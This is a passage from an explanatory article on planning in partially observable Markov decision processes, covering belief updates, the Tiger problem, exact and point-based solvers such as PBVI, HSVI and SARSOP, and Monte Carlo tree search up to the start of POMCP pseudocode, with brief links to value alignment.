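# Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Decision Problems and Its Use in Value Alignment

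## What is a partially observable decision problem?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must make a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world. The agent receives observations, which may be noisy or incomplete, and must use them to infer what is going on and decide what to do next. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is one way to plan in such a problem. A computer simulates many possible futures, each starting from a sampled guess about what is hidden, and runs most of its simulations on the actions that turn out well. MCTS became well known for its use in fully visible games such as Go. Researchers in value alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, also use it. They treat a person's goal as the hidden part of the state, so that helping the person becomes a planning problem under partial observability.

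In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trace the POMDP to Åström in 1965 and the first algorithmic study of it to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. The model spread through artificial intelligence after Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) introduced AI researchers to the operations-research work in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Engineers now use it for robots with unreliable sensors and for medical treatment under an uncertain diagnosis.

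### States, observations and beliefs

The simpler, fully observed case is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. At each step the agent sees the current state s and chooses an action a. It receives the reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier states and actions.

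The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when there is no last step. It also has a concrete reading: the expected return is the same as if the process had a chance of 1 − γ of stopping after every step, with the rewards counted in full until then. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP with no last step the best policy is just a table with one action for each state.

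In a POMDP, the agent cannot observe the state s directly. The model adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The full definition has six parts (states, actions, transitions, rewards, observations, observation probabilities), plus a discount factor and a starting distribution over states. Kaelbling and colleagues use the running example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but have no idea which.

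Such a robot could simply react to its latest observation, but then it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It needs memory. The complete record is the history h, the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and a policy could in principle assign an action to every history. Histories grow without limit, though, and most of what they contain is redundant. What matters is the belief b, the probability distribution over states given the history. The agent can keep it up to date with Bayes' rule. If it held belief b, took action a and observed o, its new belief in each state s′ is

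b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others. Dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

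The same paper illustrates the rule with a corridor of four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look identical. It starts with a belief of one third in each of those three and tries to move east. This succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west, though it stays put if a wall is in the way. It does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the fourth square rises to 0.736, so it has roughly located itself without ever seeing the goal.

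The belief is all that the agent needs to remember. The update uses only the old belief, the last action and the last observation, and the belief determines the probability of every future reward and observation under any plan. Any plan therefore has the same expected reward after two histories that lead to the same belief. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It allows a POMDP to be rewritten as an MDP whose states are beliefs, where the reward for taking action a in belief b is the expected reward Σₛ b(s)R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this is the true expected reward because the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so the agent is not rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. If the model is wrong, the calculated reward can differ from the true expected reward.

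A policy now maps beliefs to actions, and the value of a belief is the best expected return that the agent can get from it. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, write the value with t further decisions to come as a recursion:

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief that follows from a and o. The first term is the reward now. The second averages over everything the agent might observe next and assumes that it will respond well to each.

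### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a now-standard toy example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and produces a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the game restarts.

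Let p be the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. At the start p is 0.5 and opening either door is worth −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. The tiger does not move while the agent listens, so the sum in Bayes' rule drops out and

p = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Opening the right-hand door is now worth −6.5. A second growl on the left raises p to 0.7225 / 0.745, or 0.970, and opening that door is then worth about +6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, p would have returned to exactly 0.5, its value before the agent first listened.

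| Growls on one side minus growls on the other | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Worth of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Opening a door breaks even at p = 100/110, or about 0.909. (With a single step left, the threshold is 0.90, because the only alternative is to listen and lose 1.) An agent that acted on the most probable state would open a door after one growl, and although it would be right 85% of the time, it would lose on average. This is why the agent has to track the whole probability distribution over states and not just its best guess.

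The example also shows when information is valuable. Suppose an agent at 50/50 has two steps left. One growl cannot raise its belief above the threshold for opening a door, so it will listen again whatever it hears and end with −2. The first growl has no value because it cannot change what the agent does next. If the agent has three steps instead, it listens twice, and the two growls agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If they agree, it opens a door, and if they don't, it listens once more. The expected total is −2 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about +2.7. A planner that looks only one step ahead will miss the value of listening twice, because one growl has no value by itself.

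*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) expresses the comparison as a formula. If Q(b, a) is the value of taking action a at belief b and acting well afterwards, then the value of information of a is Q(b, a) minus the highest Q of any other action. For the agent with three steps left, the value of information of listening is 2.7 − (−47), or nearly 50. Most of that figure reflects how bad it is to open a door blind, so the formula is better read as the advantage of listening over the other actions than as the value of hearing a growl. A more direct measure is how much the agent's expected reward would rise if it were told where the tiger is. With one decision left, knowing this raises the best expected reward from −1 to +10, a gain of 11.

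Over the long run, with discounting, the best plan is to keep listening until one side is two growls ahead. This takes about 2.7 listens per round and yields a net gain of about 4.0. Waiting for a lead of three earns less per step, about 0.98 instead of 1.08, because the game restarts after a door is opened and each extra listen delays the next prize. If the game ended with the first door and later rewards counted in full, a lead of three would be better, since opening the door would then be worth 9.4 and the net gain would be about 5.2. The best lead also depends on how reliable listening is. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should wait for a lead of five when listening is only 65% reliable.

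The definition of a POMDP treats listening like any other action. Every action has some effect on the world and reveals something about it, even if the office robot learns only that the corridor was a dead end. The recursion for Vₜ(b) values both effects by how much they add to expected reward, so an agent that maximises it will investigate exactly as much as is needed to maximise that reward.

### Why the problem is hard

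The Tiger problem has two states, and a person can solve it on paper. Larger problems are difficult for two reasons, which Pineau and colleagues call the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history.

The curse of dimensionality comes from the number of states. With n states, a belief is a list of n probabilities, so the policy has to cover a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions. Updating the belief also takes a lot of computation, because in general it involves every pair of old and new states. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) uses a version of Battleship on a ten-by-ten grid with about 10¹⁸ states, which is too many for a computer to go through every pair between moves.

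The curse of history is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Tiger has only two states, but its three actions and two observations multiply the number of possible histories by six at each step, giving about 60 million after ten steps and more than 10¹⁵ after twenty. The two curses can occur separately, since a problem with few states may need a long horizon and one with very many states may have few histories that matter. Pineau and colleagues point out that robots could already track beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact optimal policies seemed out of reach beyond a few dozen states. They attributed this more to the complexity of the policies than to the number of states.

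Complexity theory suggests that no algorithm will remove this difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares the problem with and without full observation. An algorithm can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Few computer scientists expect a fast algorithm for any of these. The version with no observations is easier, being only NP-complete, because the agent needs just one sequence of actions rather than a response to everything it might see.

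Those results concern a finite horizon. For problems with no last step, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that whether a sufficiently good policy exists is undecidable, with or without discounting, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. The proof for the discounted case concerns exact thresholds, so approximation is still possible. Discounting shrinks distant rewards geometrically (at γ = 0.95, a reward 200 steps away counts for less than a twenty-five-thousandth of its undiscounted value), so a planner can cut the horizon off somewhere and still come as close to the true value as it likes. Without discounting, as Fijalkow and colleagues recount, no algorithm can approximate the best probability of eventually reaching a target state in every POMDP,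 even to within one third.

Even a policy that is only close to the best can be hard to find quickly. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows, for several variants of the problem, that polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within any constant factor or constant amount of the best. These are worst-case results, and a particular problem may be much easier. Fijalkow and colleagues describe an easier class, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that learns the state always knows it from then on. For this class, an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a target to any desired precision. The class includes Tiger, if the game ends when a door opens, and problems in which the agent sees everything except one component that never changes.

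### What a planner is given, and when it plans

One way planning methods differ is in whether they need an explicit model of the problem or only a simulator. An explicit model lists the transition probabilities T, the observation probabilities O and the rewards R, and is needed to apply Bayes' rule exactly. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns one sampled next state, observation and reward, without giving the probabilities behind them. The difference is trivial for Tiger, but for Battleship a table of transition probabilities would never fit in a computer, while a program that places ships and reports hits and misses is easy to write. A planner with only a simulator has to estimate from repeated samples what a planner with an explicit model can calculate, so its estimates carry sampling error.

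Planners also differ in whether they plan before acting or while acting. An offline planner computes a policy in advance for all the beliefs it expects to meet, so choosing an action later takes little computation. PBVI and SARSOP are offline solvers that concentrate on a chosen set of beliefs. An online planner looks ahead only from the agent's current belief, picks one action, waits for the observation and plans again. Pokharel notes that online planning avoids work on beliefs that never arise, and that most online planners are "anytime" algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to return a better one given more time. However, the agent has to wait for the planner before every action. MCTS is an online method and needs only a simulator.

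The two approaches combine well. Silver and Veness describe planners that compute bounds on the value offline and use them to prune the search online. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, most likely, no agent can follow an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited offline computation. In large problems, both kinds of planner therefore compute approximate solutions.

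The hidden part of a POMDP's state can be anything, such as a tiger or a fleet of ships. In *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018), it includes the agent's uncertainty about the rules by which the world operates. It can also be what a person wants. Designers of spoken dialogue systems have long treated the user's intention as a hidden state and the output of a speech recogniser as a noisy observation of it. If an assistant sees the whole visible world x but not the person's goal θ, the full state is s = (x, θ), and what the person says or does is an observation, like the tiger's growl. Asking a question takes a little of the person's time, but acting on the wrong guess may be much worse. Pokharel observes that such an assistant often has to find out the goal long before it can use the answer, a situation in which a planner with limited time is likely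 to undervalue asking. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a formalism introduced in 2016, builds on the same idea and adds the assumption that the person, unlike the tiger, wants the agent to succeed.

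## How do exact and point-based methods solve one?

Exact and point-based methods list plans rather than the value of every belief, because even Tiger has infinitely many beliefs. Over a finite horizon there are only finitely many plans, and a short list of numbers gives a plan's value at every belief.

### Conditional plans and alpha-vectors

A conditional plan consists of a first action and, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining steps. Kaelbling and colleagues draw it as a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. With one step left, a plan is a single action, so Tiger has three one-step plans. A plan's alpha-vector lists its value in each possible state. If the first entry is the value when the tiger is on the left, the vectors are (10, −100) for opening the right-hand door, (−100, 10) for opening the left-hand door and (−1, −1) for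 listening.

The agent doesn't know the state, so what a plan is worth at belief b is the average Σₛ b(s)α(s). In Tiger this is a straight line in p, the belief that the tiger is on the left. The three lines are 110p − 100, 10 − 110p and a flat line at −1. The best plan at each belief is the one whose line is highest there: the left-hand door when p is below 0.1, listening from 0.1 to 0.9, and the right-hand door above 0.9. The best achievable value therefore traces the upper edge of the three lines, which looks like a bowl with a flat bottom. With more states the lines become planes or hyperplanes, but the formula stays the same:

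V(b) = max over α in Γ of Σₛ b(s)α(s),

where Γ is the set of alpha-vectors.

The upper envelope of a set of straight lines is convex, which means that between any two beliefs it lies on or below the straight line joining their values. An observation replaces the current belief with one of several new ones, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the old belief. Because of convexity, the new beliefs are worth at least as much on average as the old one, so free information never lowers the expected return of an agent that plans well.

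### One exact backup

Exact value iteration starts with the one-step plans and works backwards from the horizon, building all the t-step plans from the (t − 1)-step plans. Each round is called a backup. According to Pineau and colleagues, Sondik showed in 1971 that a finite set of alpha-vectors represents the optimal value exactly at every finite horizon.

The solver begins by translating each old vector α into the value that it contributes before the action. For each action a and observation o it computes

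αᵃᵒ(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) α(s′).

This is the expected future value, from state s, of taking action a, observing o and then following the old plan. A new plan consists of an action and a choice of one old plan for each observation. To get its vector, the solver adds the chosen αᵃᵒ to the immediate reward R(s, a). Bayes' rule doesn't appear in this calculation because it divides by the probability of the observation, and the recursion for Vₜ(b) multiplies by the same probability. The two cancel, so the value of each new plan is still a straight line.

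One two-step plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door after a growl on the left or listen again after a growl on the right. The vector for opening the right-hand door is (10, −100), with the value for a tiger on the left given first. A growl on the left has probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, so this branch contributes (8.5, −15). Listening again after a growl on the right contributes (−0.15, −0.85), and the first listen contributes (−1, −1). Without discounting, the plan's vector is the sum of these, (7.35, −16.85).

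There are 27 two-step plans, because the agent has three choices of first action and three choices of follow-up after each of the two possible growls. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of them are needed:

| Two-step plan | Value if tiger is on the left | Value if tiger is on the right | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open the left door whatever happens | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |
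| Listen, then open the left door only after a growl on the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen, then open the right door only after a growl on the left, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen, then open the right door whatever happens | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

All five begin with listening, although the plans at the two ends tie with plans that open the same door first and listen afterwards.

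A backup turns |Γ| plans into |A| · |Γ|^|O| plans, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of possible observations. Without pruning, Tiger has 3 plans after one step, 27 after two, 2,187 after three, 14,348,907 after four, and about 6 × 10¹⁴ after five.

### Why pruning only delays the growth

Most of these plans are not the best at any belief, so a solver can discard them. This doesn't reduce the value of the best longer plans, because wherever one would have used a discarded plan, a remaining plan does at least as well. In Tiger, this reduces the 27 two-step plans to five, so the next backup produces 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187.

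The check is often simple. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) notes that a solver can at any time remove a vector if some other vector is at least as good in every state. Other useless plans are harder to find. Suppose the agent in Tiger could not listen, but could walk away for a reward of −50. Opening either door is worse than walking away in one of the two states, so the simple check would not remove walking away. Yet at every belief one door or the other is better, since opening a door is worth −45 even when both states are equally likely. To detect such plans in general, the solver has to run a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, for each vector it tests.

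More sophisticated exact algorithms are designed to avoid building useless plans. The witness algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues starts with a small set of plans and uses linear programs to look for a belief (a "witness") at which the set falls short of the true value. It adds the best plan for that belief and stops when no witness remains. Incremental Pruning, a later method, discards vectors after combining the plans for each observation, before the full set is complete.

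Even with these algorithms, the number of useful plans may grow very quickly. Pineau and colleagues note that with good pruning it often seems to grow exponentially with the horizon, which is still better than the doubly exponential growth of the worst case. They ran Incremental Pruning on three small maze problems, the largest with 92 states, and it completed only a few backups in a reasonable time. In one maze it earned no reward after more than 24 hours of computation, while their own approximate method earned 2.27 after less than seven minutes. Problems with many observations are especially hard because the number of vectors a backup can produce grows exponentially with the number of observations. Tag, in which a robot chases a person around a grid, has 870 states and 30 observations, and a single exact backup could produce more than 10²⁰ vectors before pruning.

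With an infinite horizon, the optimal value is still convex, but it may consist of infinitely many pieces, in which case the set of vectors keeps growing as long as the solver runs. Discounted Tiger is one of the easier cases. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the structure of the best plan stopped changing after 56 steps, and that after 105 steps their program could no longer detect any change in the values.

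### Point-based value iteration

Much of this work goes into beliefs that the agent will never hold. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-based value iteration*, proposed keeping only one alpha-vector for each of a small set of beliefs B. Their algorithm, PBVI, works as follows:

1. Start with a set B that contains only the initial belief, and with a single alpha-vector that assigns every state the lowest value it could possibly have, R_min/(1 − γ), where R_min is the smallest reward.
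2. Do a backup at each belief in B. For each action and observation, pick the translated old vector αᵃᵒ that is worth most at that belief. Add up these choices and the immediate reward to get one vector per action, and keep only the vector that is worth most.
3. Repeat the backups until further steps would make little difference.
4. Expand B. From each belief in B, simulate one step of every action by drawing a state, a next state and an observation at random. Compute the new beliefs with Bayes' rule, and add the one that lies farthest from the beliefs already in B.
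5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the time runs out or the policy is good enough.

Step 2 reduces the computation because, at a known belief, the solver can choose the best follow-up for each observation separately instead of forming all |A| · |Γ|^|O| combinations. The number of vectors never exceeds the number of beliefs in B, and a backup takes polynomial time. Each vector gives its plan's value in every state, so it also provides a value at every other belief. The result is never an overestimate, because the starting vector is pessimistic and leaving out a good plan can only lower the maximum.

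Tiger with γ = 0.95 shows why the choice of beliefs matters. If B contains only p = 0.5, listening beats opening a door in every backup, and the estimated value settles at −20, the value of listening forever. The first expansion adds 0.85 or 0.15, which doesn't help because opening a door after one growl still has a negative expected reward. PBVI keeps a plan that opens a door only once an expansion reaches 0.970 or 0.030. Later backups then raise the estimate at p = 0.5, where the optimal value is about 19.4.

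In a longer study of the method, Pineau and colleagues compared five ways of expanding B. When they drew beliefs at random from all possible beliefs, the reward in Tag did not improve even with more than 4,000 of them. The best rule, greedy error reduction, favours beliefs that the agent is likely to reach and where the estimate could be far off. With this rule, performance levelled off at about 250 beliefs, far fewer than the number of states, and the robot caught the person in every run. QMDP, a heuristic that needs much less computation, succeeded in only 19% of runs. It assumes that the state will become visible after the next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

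Recent applications do not always follow this advice about reachable beliefs. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) applies PBVI to computer models that engineers keep synchronized with a physical system. Its set B consists of all the beliefs that put all probability on one state, the midpoints between every two of these, the centres of every three, the centre of the whole space and some random beliefs. Excluding the random beliefs, B has 176 members with ten states but would have 166,751 with a hundred. The paper starts from the values that the agent would earn if it could see the state. This speeds up convergence, but those values are optimistic, so the solver is no longer guaranteed never to overestimate.

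### What the error bound is worth

PBVI comes with a bound on its error. Let δ be the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest belief in B, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Pineau and colleagues prove that at any horizon the error is at most

(R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward.

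The proof considers a belief b′ where the best vector is α′ but PBVI has only α, the best vector at a nearby belief b. The loss at b′ is Σₛ (α′(s) − α(s)) b′(s). Since α is at least as good as α′ at b, the loss is no greater than Σₛ (α′(s) − α(s)) (b′(s) − b(s)). The values of two plans can differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) in any state, so one backup adds an error of at most that amount times δ. Each backup's error shrinks by a factor of γ at every step, so summing the errors contributes the other factor of 1/(1 − γ). For a problem with no last step, cutting off the horizon also adds a small error.

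In Tiger with γ = 0.95 the bound is 44,000δ, so PBVI would need about 44,000 evenly spaced beliefs to guarantee an error of at most 1 over all values of p. It needs only fifteen to guarantee the same error over the beliefs that an agent starting at 50/50 can reach. These beliefs depend only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other, and the fifteen are those for leads of up to seven on either side. Beyond a lead of seven, the agent is so nearly certain that the remaining reachable beliefs lie within δ of one already in the set.

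For larger problems the bound is too loose to show whether a policy is good. No policy can be worse than the best one by more than (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when δ is less than 1 − γ. In Tag, the error estimates of Pineau and colleagues fell below this trivial limit only once there were more beliefs than states, long after the reward had stopped improving. They call the bound "quite loose" but found it useful for choosing which belief to add next. The bound also applies to the estimated value, not to the policy's actual performance, which sometimes dropped as the set grew.

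### Bounds from both sides: HSVI and SARSOP

A solver can do better by measuring its error as it runs. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced HSVI, which keeps both a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. The alpha-vectors supply the lower bound. For the upper bound, the solver stores a set of beliefs, each with a value at least as high as the true one. Because the optimal value is convex, interpolating between these stored values gives an upper bound for any belief in between. A simple initial upper bound comes from assuming that the agent can see the state. In Tiger with γ = 0.95, such an agent would earn 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 200, while an agent that only ever listened would get −20. The true value, 19.4, lies between these two bounds, and the solver works to close the gap.

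HSVI repeatedly follows a path of simulated actions and observations from the initial belief. At each belief it takes the action with the highest upper bound on its value. If that bound is too high, exploring the action lowers it, and another action takes its place. HSVI then follows the observation that contributes most to the gap between the upper and lower bounds at the initial belief, given how likely the observation is and how uncertain the value is afterwards. To reach a gap of ε at the initial belief, the path can stop after t steps once the gap there is below ε/γᵗ, because discounting will shrink it to ε. The solver then backs up the beliefs along the path. It returns a policy with a proven limit on how far it falls short of the best one. Smith and Simmons report speedups of more than 100 times on some benchmarks.

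*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) focuses on the beliefs an agent would reach by acting optimally, which may be far fewer than those it could reach under some sequence of actions. In Tiger, an agent that kept listening could build up a lead of any size, but an optimal agent opens a door at a lead of two and so only ever holds five different beliefs. The paper proves that a solver given a set of beliefs that closely covers those reached by an optimal policy can find a near-optimal value in time polynomial in the size of that set. However, nobody knows which beliefs these are without knowing the optimal policy. Without the covering set, approximating the value is NP-hard, even when a small covering set exists.

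SARSOP therefore estimates the set and refines the estimate as it learns more. It selects actions and observations as HSVI does, but it follows a path deeper when the values of similar beliefs suggest that doing so will raise the lower bound at the initial belief. It stops early where narrowing the gap between the bounds further would not help. It focuses on the lower bound because finding one good action is enough to raise that bound at a belief, while the upper bound falls only when the bounds on all the competing actions do.

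The solver also prunes much more aggressively. If the upper bound on one action's value is below the lower bound on another's, an optimal agent would never take the first action, so SARSOP discards the sampled beliefs that follow from it. It can then discard alpha-vectors that are not the best near any remaining belief, even if they are useful elsewhere. The check covers a small neighbourhood around each belief in case the agent strays slightly from the expected path.

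Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP with HSVI2, an improved version of HSVI, on six robot tasks, and SARSOP was substantially faster on five. In Tag, SARSOP reached an average reward of −6.13 in six seconds, while HSVI2 reached −7.43 in the same time and −6.40 after two hours. PBVI had needed about two and a half hours to reach −6.75 in the earlier experiments, which used a different computer. The largest task, in which a robot had to find its way across an area with damaged bridges, had 15,517 states and took SARSOP an hour and a half.

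*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) calls both solvers state of the art and tries to improve their upper bounds. SARSOP builds its upper bound partly from precomputed values for beliefs that put all probability on one state. The paper proposes tighter values for these beliefs that still take a manageable amount of time to compute.

### When part of the state is visible

HSVI2 was faster than SARSOP only on Rock Sample, where a rover on a seven-by-seven grid uses a noisy sensor to find out which of eight rocks are valuable. Both solvers reached the same reward, HSVI2 in 250 seconds and SARSOP in 400. Kurniawati and colleagues explain that HSVI2 computed only some of the entries in each alpha-vector, which it could do because the rover always knows its own position.

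A mixed-observability model makes this saving systematic by splitting the state into a visible part x and a hidden part y, so the agent needs a probability distribution only over y. The solver keeps a separate set of alpha-vectors for each x, with one entry per possible y in each vector. The full belief in Rock Sample has 12,545 entries, but once the rover's position is known, only the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of good and bad rocks remain. In Tag, the belief shrinks from 870 entries to 30. The public implementation, AdaCompNUS's *SARSOP*, uses this representation.

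An assistant that must infer a person's goal θ fits this model exactly. With ten possible goals, its belief has ten entries no matter how large the visible world is. But the solver still needs alpha-vectors for every visible state that might occur, so a large world still requires a lot of computation.

### What the solvers need and what they return

All of these methods need an explicit model, because a backup uses the model's probabilities to compute exact averages. Each alpha-vector has an entry for every state, and in general the solver computes each entry by summing over every possible next state. PBVI, HSVI and SARSOP also assume a known initial belief, or a few possible ones, because otherwise they could not determine which beliefs are reachable.

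In return, the agent gets a reusable policy. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes SARSOP's output as a finite set of alpha-vectors, each labelled with an action. The agent computes the value of each vector at its current belief and takes the action attached to the vector with the highest value. It then updates its belief and repeats the process.

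Sometimes the agent can act without tracking a belief. Kaelbling and colleagues turned their solution to Tiger into a graph in which each node has an action and each observation leads to another node. If the agent starts at 50/50, it needs only five nodes, one for each lead from two more growls on the left to two more on the right, and it only has to remember which node it is at. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) points out that any finite set of alpha-vectors has an equivalent graph, which an agent can follow by looking up each move in a table. But there is no general limit on the size of such a graph, and the one for Tiger grows as listening becomes less reliable.

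HSVI and SARSOP also return the gap between their two bounds at the initial belief. If the model is correct, the policy is provably within that gap of the best one. The policy may still work if the model is inaccurate. Pineau and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to find a patient in a nursing home. They planned with a simplified model, in which the robot always knew its position and moved exactly as intended, then ran the policy in a realistic simulator where neither was true. In the run they describe, the robot searched a side room, left when it was fairly sure that nobody was there, and found the patient at the end of the corridor. Under QMDP, the robot stopped at the entrance to the room because the patient was equally likely to be in any of three directions.

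The number of states remains the main limit. Point-based methods greatly reduce the number of plans a solver has to consider, but the solver still has to compute a value for each plan in every state. In the version of Battleship with 10¹⁸ states, a single alpha-vector would be too large to store.

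## How does Monte Carlo tree search plan with beliefs?

Monte Carlo tree search never builds an alpha-vector, so it does not run out of memory on a problem like Battleship. The computation it needs depends mainly on the number and length of its simulations, and much less on the number of states.

### Tree search when the state is visible

In a fully observed problem, the agent's current state is the root of a search tree, and the other nodes are states that earlier simulations have reached. For each action a in state s, the tree stores N(s, a), the number of simulations that have tried it there, and Q(s, a), the average return that followed. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, divide each simulation into four steps:

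1. Selection: starting at the root, choose an action, let the simulator produce the next state, and repeat until the simulation leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: add the new state to the tree.
3. Rollout: continue from the new state by a simple fixed rule, such as choosing actions at random, and record the return.
4. Backup: go back along the path and update the count and average of every action taken.

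Each simulation adds only one node, so the tree grows deepest where the selection step goes most often. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root.

According to *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024), Coulom named Monte Carlo tree search and took inspiration from an earlier algorithm called adaptive multistage sampling. That algorithm's running time does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. A planner can reduce this growth by abandoning bad actions early. Ruling out half of the actions at every step would cut the work of a ten-step search to about a thousandth.

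The difficulty is that an action may look bad only because its first few simulations were unlucky. A gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts has the same problem, which statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem. The UCB1 rule (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") deals with it by adding a bonus to each average. In a search tree, it chooses the action that maximises

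Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, log is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The bonus shrinks as simulations try the action more often and grows slowly while they try others. Actions that no simulation has tried come first.

Suppose a node has had ten visits. One action has an average return of 2 after eight tries, and another has an average return of 1 after two. The square-root terms in UCB1 are √(ln 10 / 8) ≈ 0.54 and √(ln 10 / 2) ≈ 1.07. With c = 1, the scores are 2.54 and 2.07, so UCB1 chooses the action with the better average. With c = 3, they are 3.61 and 4.22, so it chooses the action with fewer tries. The choice switches at c ≈ 1.86.

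*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses the rule for rewards between 0 and 1 and with c = √2. With this constant, the probability that an average plus its bonus is below the true mean is at most 1/t⁴ after t plays in total, for any given number of tries. The gambler therefore rarely gives up on the best machine by mistake. The paper proves that the expected number of plays of a worse machine is at most 8 log n / Δ² plus a small constant, where n is the total number of plays and Δ is the difference between its mean and the best one. If two machines pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the gambler will play the worse one at most about 823 times in 10,000 on average. In general, no rule can make the number of worse plays grow more slowly than logarithmically. A gambler who picks a machine at random in a fixed share of plays will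 lose an amount that grows in proportion to n.

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced UCT ("UCB applied to trees"), which treats every node of the tree as a separate bandit problem. They tested it on artificial two-player games in which each move has a random value. UCT found the correct move after roughly B^(D/2) simulations, where B is the number of moves per turn and D is the number of turns. For a game with two moves per turn and 20 turns, that is on the order of a thousand simulations, although there are about a million possible games. A search that chose moves uniformly at random kept making a significant share of wrong choices however long it ran, because it valued each move as if both players would play randomly afterwards.

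### POMCP, line by line

Each node in UCT's search tree normally represents a state, which the agent can't observe in a POMDP. The nodes could represent beliefs instead, since a POMDP is an MDP over beliefs, but the planner would then have to apply Bayes' rule at every step of every simulation. They could also represent histories, which the agent can always see, but this seems to require a program that samples the next observation from the history alone, and such a program is usually hard to write. Silver and Veness's 2010 algorithm, Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), uses histories in the tree while still running an ordinary simulator of states. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) still describes POMCP as widely adopted.

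Each node stands for a history h and stores a visit count N(h) and a set of particles B(h), which are sampled states. For each action a there is also a node ha, with a count N(ha) and an average return V(ha). An observation o after that action leads to the history hao. In slightly simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
SEARCH(h)
 1  repeat until time runs out:
 2      draw a state s at random from B(h)
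 3      SIMULATE(s, h, 0)
 4  return the action a with the highest V(ha)

SIMULATE(s, h, depth)
 5  if γ^depth < ε: return 0
 6  if h is not in the tree:
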